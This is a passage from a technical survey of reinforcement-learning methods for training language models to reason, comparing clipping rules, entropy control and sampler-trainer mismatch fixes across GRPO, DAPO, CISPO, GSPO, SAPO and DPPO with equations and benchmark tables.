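| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B, average of seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

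KL-Cov beat GRPO on every benchmark at both model sizes, and its entropy was more than ten times as high after GRPO's had leveled off. Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on one benchmark, AMC. However, Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the resulting model's accuracy. Their fitted curve describes training without intervention and can't be used to choose how much entropy to preserve.

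### DAPO

Clip-higher comes from DAPO, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, developed at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results with GRPO on the Qwen2.5-32B base model and scored only 30 on AIME 2024, against 47 for DeepSeek's own run on that model. Entropy had collapsed, and the responses in some groups were nearly identical. DAPO drops the KL penalty and maximizes

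$$\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)$$

It keeps GRPO's standardized advantages and makes four changes:

- *Clip-higher* separates the two clipping limits, with $\epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2$ and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$.
- *Dynamic sampling* replaces prompts whose responses all have equal rewards.
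- *Token-level loss* averages over all tokens in the group, as the previous section describes. Yu and colleagues found that averaging within each response penalized long gibberish too weakly and let entropy and length grow in an unhealthy way.
- *Overlong reward shaping* deals with responses that reach the length limit. The team first excluded these from the loss, then added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point from its reward of 1.

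They trained on 17,000 mathematical problems with whole-number answers, using 16 responses per problem and 16 gradient updates per round of sampling. They added the changes one after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score, average of 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + Excluding overlong responses | 36 |
| + Clip-higher | 38 |
| + Length penalty | 41 |
| + Token-level loss | 42 |
| + Dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

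DAPO beat DeepSeek's run by three points with half as many training steps. Clip-higher, the change aimed at entropy, added only two points, while dynamic sampling added eight and the two treatments of overlong responses added nine combined. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the changes were added, and the test has only 30 questions, so a two-point gain is weak evidence. Dynamic sampling requires extra responses, but Yu and colleagues found that it did not greatly lengthen training, because the model needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

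### How clipping changes entropy

The argument for clip-higher is that the upper limit on the probability ratio restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token at probability 0.01 loses its gradient once it passes 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens affected by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

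Raising the limit to 1.28 lets the rare token reach a probability of 0.0128. The difference is small for one batch but compounds. If the token rises to its limit every time, it goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of the 22 needed under the old limit. Yu and colleagues left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed both clipping limits in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. In a pretrained model, both limits act mostly on unlikely tokens. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by stopping these tokens from becoming more likely, while the lower limit raises entropy by stopping them from becoming even less likely.

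Their proof assumes that one token has nearly all the probability at each position. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A randomly initialized model, whose distribution is close to uniform, showed no such effect.

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by training models on random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, because the upper clip had the stronger effect. They also applied the same update to copies of one partly trained model, with different clips switched on. The upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern in individual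 tokens during GRPO training.

Clipping explains only part of the entropy collapse. With real rewards, entropy fell even without the upper clip, as the covariance result predicts. Removing that clip did make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers more varied. Its average pass@32, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts, was 58.5% without the upper clip and 53.5% with ordinary clipping. Average accuracy per attempt was nearly the same, at 38.2% and 38.0%, respectively.

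### Where clip-higher fails

Clip-higher has no effect when training is fully on-policy, because clipping never occurs. Entropy still collapses in that setting, as it did in Cui and colleagues' on-policy run. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes clip-higher as largely inactive whenever the ratios stay near 1. Clip-higher had much more opportunity to take effect in DAPO, which used 16 updates per round.

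Clip-higher may also fail to keep a long run stable. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, it raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training gradually became unstable and accuracy declined. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes similar trouble with a search agent trained on one or a few GPUs. Entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the next two. Clip-higher alone was not enough in the fourth, and Clip-Cov produced a damped oscillation in the fifth. This is one practitioner's experience with one task, but it shows that a fix for collapse can push entropy too high.

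Hard problems make overshooting more likely. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved. Ordinary training made about 6% of them solvable. Raising the upper clip limit increased entropy sharply without making noticeably more of them solvable, and the outcome was very sensitive to the exact limit. They attribute this to the rare correct responses. One gradient step on such a response takes probability away from the model's usual tokens but is too small to teach it the new solution, so the model becomes less certain everywhere and its next samples are more random.

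### Entropy bonuses and high-entropy tokens

The traditional remedy, an entropy bonus, has the same difficulty. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy. On Qu and colleagues' hard problems, combining a bonus with a KL penalty made entropy explode, and the model never recovered.

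An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty at every position, including those where only one token makes sense. Later methods are more selective. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found high entropy at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and where models check or correct themselves. Their method adds a capped amount to the advantage of uncertain tokens. No gradient flows through this amount, so the policy learns more from uncertain tokens it has already generated without being rewarded for becoming more uncertain.

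Wang and colleagues (2025) trained only on the minority of tokens with high entropy. According to *PEAR* (2025), they found that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from these tokens. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method matched or outperformed training on all tokens. It also describes SIREN, which applies an entropy term only to plausible tokens at uncertain positions and keeps uncertainty near a set level instead of maximizing it.

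### Holding entropy at a target

STARE intervenes only when entropy drops below a target. It is based on a token-level version of the covariance result. If the policy samples a token with probability $p$ and advantage $\hat A$, the update changes entropy at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-\hat A\,\Big[p(\log p+H)-\sum_v\pi_v^2(\log\pi_v+H)\Big]$$

For a position with three possible tokens, this gives:

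| Probability of the sampled token | Change in entropy per unit step, $\hat A=1$ | Change in entropy per unit step, $\hat A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.040 | +0.040 |
| 0.09 | +0.372 | −0.372 |
| 0.01 | +0.230 | −0.230 |

Reinforcing a rare token changes entropy much more than reinforcing a likely one, but the policy samples rare tokens much less often. Weighted by probability, the changes in each column add up to zero, so entropy would stay the same on average if advantages were unrelated to how likely tokens are. Collapse comes from a slight imbalance, and Luo and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that slightly reweighting tokens is enough to reverse it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) similarly divides token updates into four kinds, two that raise entropy and two that lower it.

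The method works as follows.

1. After each batch, it compares average entropy with the target.
2. If entropy is too low, it finds the least likely tokens in the responses with positive advantages and gives them more weight. One version also gives less weight to the least likely tokens in responses with negative advantages.
3. Once entropy is back at the target, it returns to ordinary GRPO.

Luo and colleagues report stable training for over 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models and 1,500 steps with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 4 to 8 points higher than with DAPO and other methods. But the mechanism only pushes entropy upwards. If entropy rises above the target for another reason, STARE relies on GRPO's usual tendency to reduce it, which may not be enough on problems like those in *POPE*.

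### Does low entropy cause the plateau?

Jia and colleagues tested whether raising entropy early in training has a lasting benefit. They trained Qwen3-8B for 500 steps with GRPO, with an entropy bonus in the loss, or with an entropy bonus in the reward, then continued all three runs with plain GRPO for another 500 steps. The bonuses raised entropy, but after they were removed, the runs returned to the baseline's behavior and reached no higher accuracy. The experiment did not test what would happen if the bonuses continued.

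They also warn that averaging many runs, as Cui and colleagues did, can make the link between entropy and accuracy look more consistent than it is in individual runs. They cite a scaling study in which GSPO and CISPO, two methods with different clipping rules, leveled off at higher accuracy than DAPO. A plateau can therefore depend on the algorithm as well as on the model and data.

Jia and colleagues' method, reward budgeting, divides a fixed reward among the correct responses to a prompt, without controlling entropy. If one response in eight is correct, it gets the whole reward, and if four are correct, each gets a quarter. Training therefore reinforces rare successes more strongly than correct responses to problems the model already solves. They report gains of up to 10 points on AIME, often with lower entropy than the baseline. High entropy is evidently not necessary for better results,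 although a policy still needs some variety in its responses to discover solutions.

### The pass@k dispute

Variety matters most in the debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models scored higher at large $k$. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did add new reasoning patterns.

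An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%.

Cui and colleagues accept that such a ceiling exists when entropy runs out, but they blame the loss of entropy rather than reinforcement learning itself. Several replies to Yue and colleagues report abilities that the base model lacked. One is ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training. Park and colleagues describe it as combining clip-higher with a KL penalty to keep entropy stable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Verma sides with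 Yue and colleagues, concluding from small-scale experiments that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's abilities but does not expand them.

Park and colleagues count their results as support for expansion, but their reported gain in pass@32 is over ordinary GRPO-style training, not over the base model. That gain shows only that different clipping can preserve more of the model's range.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the base model could in principle write any solution. But if a correct solution has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly miss it, and so will training that relies on the model's own samples. Pass@k can also overstate what a model can solve, because some correct final answers come from faulty reasoning or luck, and more attempts make such answers more likely.

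*POPE* offers a practical way past this limit. With 32 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO's training set. Directly optimizing pass@k did not help with hard problems, because it also needs an occasional success to learn from. Qu and colleagues instead trained the model on a mix of unaided attempts and attempts in which it completed the beginning of a human-written solution. The trained model solved about 10% more of the hard problems without assistance. On standard competition benchmarks, it reached up to 58% on a single attempt and 83% with 16 attempts, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model. Since the improvement depended on human solutions, it does not refute Yue and colleagues' claim about models that learn only from their own attempts.

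## New clipping rules for long responses and mismatched samplers (2025–2026)

In PPO, GRPO and DAPO, a token's importance ratio determines whether it still gets a gradient. Clip-higher raises the upper limit on that ratio, but no choice of limits solves two problems that laboratories found when training large models on long responses. The ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, and its two probabilities often come from different programs, which compute different probabilities for the same token even before any training.

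### How the ratio misstates a change

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which PPO's clipping stops updates to a token whose probability has barely changed but allows them for one whose probability has changed much more. The first token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, a gain of about 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, so it loses its gradient. The second falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a loss of 0.19. Its ratio is 0.81, just inside the lower limit of 0.8, so training can push it down further.

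The *total variation distance* measures such movement directly. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens, which equals half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks $|\rho-1|$ only for the sampled token, which gives a very noisy estimate of the average. Suppose one other token gains the 0.19 that the common token lost, rising from 0.01 to 0.20. Then $|\rho-1|$ is 0.19 in 99% of samples and 19 in the other 1%. Half the average is 0.19, the correct distance, but a single sample almost never triggers the clip.

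Clip-higher loosens the limit on rare tokens but doesn't remove it. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and clip-higher, removing both the upper and lower limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made the reward rise considerably faster, and worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning until entropy collapsed, as expected from Park and colleagues' finding that the lower clip raises entropy.

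### Two programs with different probabilities

Most training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. The programs round numbers differently and perform operations in a different order, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. With $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the sampling program's probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the training program's, the full importance ratio has two factors:

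$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

The first factor comes from the mismatch, and the second comes from training and starts at 1. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer gives it 0.013, the ratio is 1.3 before any update, already over DAPO's limit of 1.28. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities with the trainer and clip only the second factor. The mismatch then no longer affects clipping, but the data still come from a slightly different policy.

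The mismatch can be large enough to stop learning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a run in which the reward did not rise because the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was only about 0.9. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller models with a conventional architecture.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. Each of their expert layers contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. If two experts have scores of 0.501 and 0.499, a rounding difference or a small parameter update can swap their order and send the token through different weights. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after a single gradient update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, about 10% of the experts used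 for the same response had changed. These changes make token ratios fluctuate drastically for reasons unrelated to what the policy has learned.

### CISPO

MiniMax first trained its model with GRPO, but long reasoning failed to develop. Its researchers attributed this mainly to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which a model uses to reconsider its reasoning, were rare in the base model. After the first update on a batch, their ratios often exceeded the limit, so they contributed nothing to later updates. With 16 updates per batch, clip-higher was not enough to fix this.

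Clipped importance-sampling policy optimization (CISPO) caps the weight of a token instead of removing its gradient. It maximizes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

where sg (stop-gradient) means that the program treats the weight as a constant. This is REINFORCE with a capped importance ratio, GRPO's standardized advantages and DAPO's average over tokens.

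Suppose the first update raises the probability of a token in a correct response from 0.01 to 0.015. DAPO gives the token no gradient in the remaining 15 updates unless other tokens' updates bring its ratio back down. With a cap of 2, CISPO gives it a weight of 1.5, which can rise to 2 but never drops to zero. The cap slightly biases the gradient, which Lambert describes as a tradeoff for lower variance while keeping every token's gradient. But CISPO doesn't stop a token's probability from moving further after it has already moved a long way.

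MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training the Qwen2.5-32B base model on the problems in DAPO's training set. CISPO scored higher on AIME 2024 than both after the same number of steps, and matched DAPO in half as many. The reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1 itself took three weeks on 512 GPUs. During that run, some prompts led to extremely long, repetitive responses whose large gradients threatened stability. As a safeguard outside the loss, MiniMax stopped generating a response once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99. MiniMax kept using CISPO for its next generation of models, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes.

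### GSPO

Zheng and colleagues, on Alibaba's Qwen team, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about token ratios. They saw GRPO runs on large models collapse, and could not recover them by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clipping range, response length or prompts. They blamed the token ratios, arguing that a ratio based on one sampled token cannot correct for the change of policy and only adds noise, which accumulates over a long response. Because the reward is given for the whole response, they argued that the ratio should also be computed over the whole response.

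Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

and maximizes

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)$$

Clipping removes the gradient from a whole response or leaves it intact, and all tokens in a response get the same weight. The limits have to be much tighter than PPO's, because averaging over many tokens brings $s_i$ close to 1. The team set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. These limits let the probability of a 1,000-token response fall to 0.74 times or rise to 1.49 times its old value. For 10,000 tokens, the range is from 0.05 to 55 times.

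In the Qwen team's experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO trained stably and reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same computation, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The team had tuned GRPO's clipping range for the comparison. Unlike GSPO, GRPO also needed a workaround for changes in which experts the model activated. The team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

GSPO may work for a different reason than the one its team gave. The weight $s_i$ is a root of the response's true importance ratio, so it does not correct for the change of policy either. With such tight limits, it is also usually so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes almost nothing. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) proposes that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses, which keeps the policy from moving too far, and that the weights are unnecessary.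 It reports preliminary support from runs on a related mixture-of-experts model.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that whole-response probabilities are less sensitive to differences between the sampling and training programs, so training could use the sampler's probabilities without recomputing them. Averaging does reduce random errors. If each token's log-probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the error in the average over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.0002. But GSPO's clipping limits are hundreds of times tighter than GRPO's. If the standard deviation per token were 0.1, the standard deviation for the average would be 0.001, more than twice the limits, and the mismatch alone would cause clipping in many responses.

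Clipping whole responses can waste data. In a correct response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a ratio of 1.5 raises $s_i$ to just over 1.0004, and all 1,000 tokens lose their gradient. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating an entire chain of reasoning as one unit. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) points out that GSPO weights all tokens in a response equally, despite evidence that high-entropy tokens matter most. Its method splits a response into groups of tokens with similar entropy and gives each group its own ratio and clipping limit. GSPO also divides each response's gradient by its length, so it retains the length bias that Dr. GRPO removes.

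Results from agent tasks favor GSPO. *ARLArena* (2026) compared it with GRPO, CISPO and a soft version of clipping on multi-turn tasks, and found that GSPO's clipping by response was a key factor in stable training. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a series of tasks, uses GSPO throughout for its stability.

### SAPO

The soft version of clipping is soft adaptive policy optimization (SAPO), which Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, also on the Qwen team, introduced four months after GSPO. It replaces the clipped ratio in GRPO's objective with a smooth function:

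$$f(\rho)=\frac4\tau\,\sigma\big(\tau(\rho-1)\big),\qquad f'(\rho)=4p(1-p),\quad p=\sigma\big(\tau(\rho-1)\big)$$

The derivative $f'(\rho)$ is a gate that multiplies the token's ordinary gradient. It is 1 at a ratio of 1 and falls smoothly on either side. At $\tau=1$, the gate is 0.94 at a ratio of 1.5, 0.79 at 2, 0.42 at 3 and 0.07 at 5. In GSPO, the token with a ratio of 1.5 removes the whole response's gradient. In SAPO, that token loses 6% of its own gradient and the other 999 tokens are unaffected.

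The temperature $\tau$ is 1 for tokens with positive advantages and 1.05 for the rest, so the gate closes slightly faster for penalized tokens. Gao and colleagues consider updates that lower a token's probability riskier because they raise the probabilities of other tokens, most of which make no sense at that position.

SAPO provably behaves much like GSPO with a smooth limit when ratios are close to 1 and vary little within a response. The average gate then differs from a gate computed for the whole response by at most $\tau^2/4$ times the variance of the log-ratios. In over 100,000 responses, this variance was usually below 0.02, so the difference is usually at most about 0.005.

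Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, SAPO trained stably and reached higher accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks than GSPO and GRPO, both of which collapsed early. GSPO's own paper had reported stable training with the same hyperparameters from a fine-tuned version of the same base model, so one successful run is weak evidence that a clipping rule is stable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that every method, including SAPO, may eventually become unstable. SAPO also did better than GSPO and GRPO on Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images.

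In a test of different temperatures for penalized tokens, training was most stable at 1.05 and least stable at 0.95. Such a strong effect is surprising because the two temperatures give nearly the same gate. At a ratio of 1.5, the gate is 0.93 for the higher temperature and 0.95 for the lower one. Differences between runs may explain part of the effect.

SAPO still depends on the ratio, so it does not correct the fault that Qi and colleagues identified. The token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 keeps 99% of its gradient, while the one that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 loses almost all of it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) partly corrects this by making the clipping limit depend on the token's current probability $p$. In the simplest version, the limit is $\epsilon=\alpha p+\beta$ with a negative $\alpha$. With $\alpha=-0.3$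 and $\beta=0.4$, a token at 0.01 can rise by about 40% before it loses its gradient, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 13%.

### Reducing the mismatch directly

Developers can try to make the sampling and training programs compute the same probabilities instead of changing the clipping rule. MiniMax compared the two programs layer by layer and found that most of the error came from the output layer, where some values are very large. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward began to rise. According to Qi and colleagues, other teams have used higher precision in more of the computation or matched the two programs' operations exactly. One option is FP16, a 16-bit format with ten bits for the fraction instead of the seven in the more common BF16. Its rounding errors are an eighth as large, but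 it covers a much smaller range of values. Exact matching often works only with particular programs or model architectures, and teams that use low precision for speed have to accept some mismatch.

Training can also reuse routing decisions in mixture-of-experts models. The Qwen team's earlier workaround, Routing Replay, stores the experts that the old policy used for each token and makes the new policy use them when it computes the ratio. GRPO did not converge properly on the team's model without it. Rollout routing replay (R3) records the experts used in the sampling program and reuses them in the training program, which removes the mismatch caused by the two programs choosing different experts. Replay takes additional memory and communication, and Zheng and colleagues suspected that reusing old routes also limits what the model can learn.

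Truncated importance sampling leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it by weighting each token by $\min(\rho,C)$, where $\rho$ has the sampler's probability in its denominator. The cap $C$ prevents a few rare tokens from dominating the gradient. Without any other clipping, this is the same update as CISPO. Masked importance sampling instead discards tokens or responses with extreme weights. Qi and colleagues think neither approach balances speed and stability well.

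### DPPO

Qi and colleagues' own method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's idea of removing the gradient from tokens that have moved too far but measures the distance differently. TRPO's original bound is vacuous without discounting, so they first derived one for responses of at most $T$ tokens. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the data, $\rho_t$ the ratio of $\pi$'s token probability to $\mu$'s, and $\xi$ the largest absolute reward. The surrogate objective is

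$$L'_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]$$

It adds up the effects of changing one token's probability at a time, as if $\mu$ still wrote the rest of the response. The error comes from $\pi$ also writing the later tokens differently, and limiting that error in two ways gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'_\mu(\pi)-4\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big]$$

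where $D_t$ is the total variation distance between the two policies at position $t$ and $D_{\max}$ is the largest such distance at any position. The first bound is better for very small changes, and the second is better for long responses with larger changes.

If rewards are 0 or 1, a response has 10,000 tokens and the distance is 0.001 at every position, the two penalties are 200 and 40. The expected reward cannot change by more than 1, so neither bound guarantees anything. At a distance of 0.00001, the first penalty falls to 0.02. The theory supports limiting this distance but does not guarantee improvement at DPPO's thresholds of 0.15 or 0.2 per token.

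DPPO multiplies each token's term $\rho_t\hat A_t$ by a mask:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\hat A_t>0,\ \rho_t>1\text{ and }D>\delta\\0&\text{if }\hat A_t<0,\ \rho_t<1\text{ and }D>\delta\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Like PPO's clip, the mask never blocks an update that brings a token back towards its old probability. Computing $D$ exactly would require storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position. The binary approximation distinguishes only the sampled token from all others, which leaves

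$$D_{\text{TV}}^{\text{Bin}}=\big|\mu(y_t)-\pi(y_t)\big|$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}^{\text{Bin}}=\mu(y_t)\log\frac{\mu(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}+\big(1-\mu(y_t)\big)\log\frac{1-\mu(y_t)}{1-\pi(y_t)}$$

Both need only numbers that training already computes. They can underestimate the true distance because they miss shifts in probability among the other tokens. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same, so the omission seems to matter little in practice.

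The table shows the weight that several rules give a token's gradient, before multiplying by the advantage. GRPO's limits are 0.8 and 1.28, CISPO's cap is 3, and DPPO uses the binary total variation distance with $\delta=0.15$. GSPO is missing because its weight depends on the whole response.

| Change in probability | Advantage | Ratio | GRPO with clip-higher | CISPO | SAPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
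| 0.0001 → 0.01 | Positive | 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.50 → 0.70 | Positive | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | Negative | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.01 → 0.005 | Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

The choice of threshold affects whether the update in Qi and colleagues' own example is blocked. Most of their large experiments with total variation used $\delta=0.2$, which allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because the change is 0.19. The KL version blocks it because the binary divergence is 0.18, above the threshold of 0.05. The large experiments also capped every weight at 5, so the rare token in the first row would have a weight of 5 instead of 100.

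### Which updates cause collapse

Qi and colleagues compared the rules on the same set of already solvable math problems that they used in their work on PPO's critic. They took four gradient steps on each batch. DPPO reached nearly full reward. Without a mask, the difference between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities kept growing until performance collapsed, even at a learning rate of about $10^{-6}$. Capping the weights at 3, as in CISPO, brought the collapse earlier. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap biases training against rare tokens, much as PPO's clip does.

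Training also collapsed when the policy's change was measured from the trainer's recomputed old probabilities instead of the sampler's. One method that clipped the ratio between the trainer's new and recomputed old probabilities failed despite having a trust region, and so did DPPO when the team measured its divergence from the recomputed probabilities. Using the sampler's probabilities directly avoids the collapse and, by the team's estimate, reduces training computation by about 25%.

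They then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep the unmasked method stable. In below-average responses, blocking updates to tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more was enough. A limit of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 limit, so a tiny share of the data caused the collapse. Qi and colleagues think that strongly penalizing high-probability tokens may damage the model's existing knowledge.

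### DPPO on reasoning and preference rewards

The larger reasoning experiments used about 13,000 of DAPO's math problems and five setups, four with 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models and one with a dense 8-billion-parameter model. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clip-higher and ended with higher accuracy in all five. CISPO collapsed on the mixture-of-experts base model without routing replay (R3), and GRPO collapsed on a version that had already learned to reason. DPPO without R3 did better than the other methods with it, and adding R3 improved DPPO further. DPPO was also less sensitive to its threshold than GRPO was to its upper clipping limit.

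Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO in ordinary RLHF, with a learned reward model. It raised the reward faster and further than GRPO for Gemma-2-9B-It and for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They evaluated the Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also has a version of the win rate that corrects for response length:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
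| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

DPPO leads GRPO by about 8 points in raw win rate but 4 after the length correction. Both trained models come from step 150. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, a case of over-optimization. Like PPO's clip, DPPO limits only the policy change within one batch, so it does not replace a KL penalty or early stopping when the reward is a learned model.

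### The dispute over trust regions

Qi and colleagues conclude that stable training requires a trust region even at very low learning rates. CISPO is evidence against this as a general rule, because it does not limit how far a token's probability can move, yet MiniMax has trained several generations of large models with it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also cites a large comparison of algorithms in which CISPO had the best long-run performance.

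The size of the mismatch may partly explain the disagreement. MiniMax had repaired its output layer, whereas Qi and colleagues used BF16 in their stability tests to expose numerical problems. Their larger experiments in which CISPO collapsed completely also did not use routing replay. But mismatched experts cannot fully explain CISPO's problems, because its accuracy on AIME 2025 also declined during training on the dense model, which has no experts.

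Alternatively, only penalized responses may need a limit. Lambert describes tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which applies no importance weight to responses with positive rewards and keeps the weight between 0 and 1 for those with negative rewards. This fits the finding that a loose limit on falling probabilities was enough to prevent collapse. Such a limit is much weaker than PPO's clip or TRPO's constraint, so the two camps may disagree less about what training needs than their conclusions suggest.

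## Head-to-head comparisons of the algorithms (2024–2026)

Many of the scores in earlier sections come from papers that introduce an algorithm, and their authors had more reason to tune the new method than the baselines. From 2024 on, several groups compared existing algorithms using the same starting models and, as far as possible, the same data. Their rankings still differ, with PPO placed anywhere from first to near the bottom.

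### PPO against DPO

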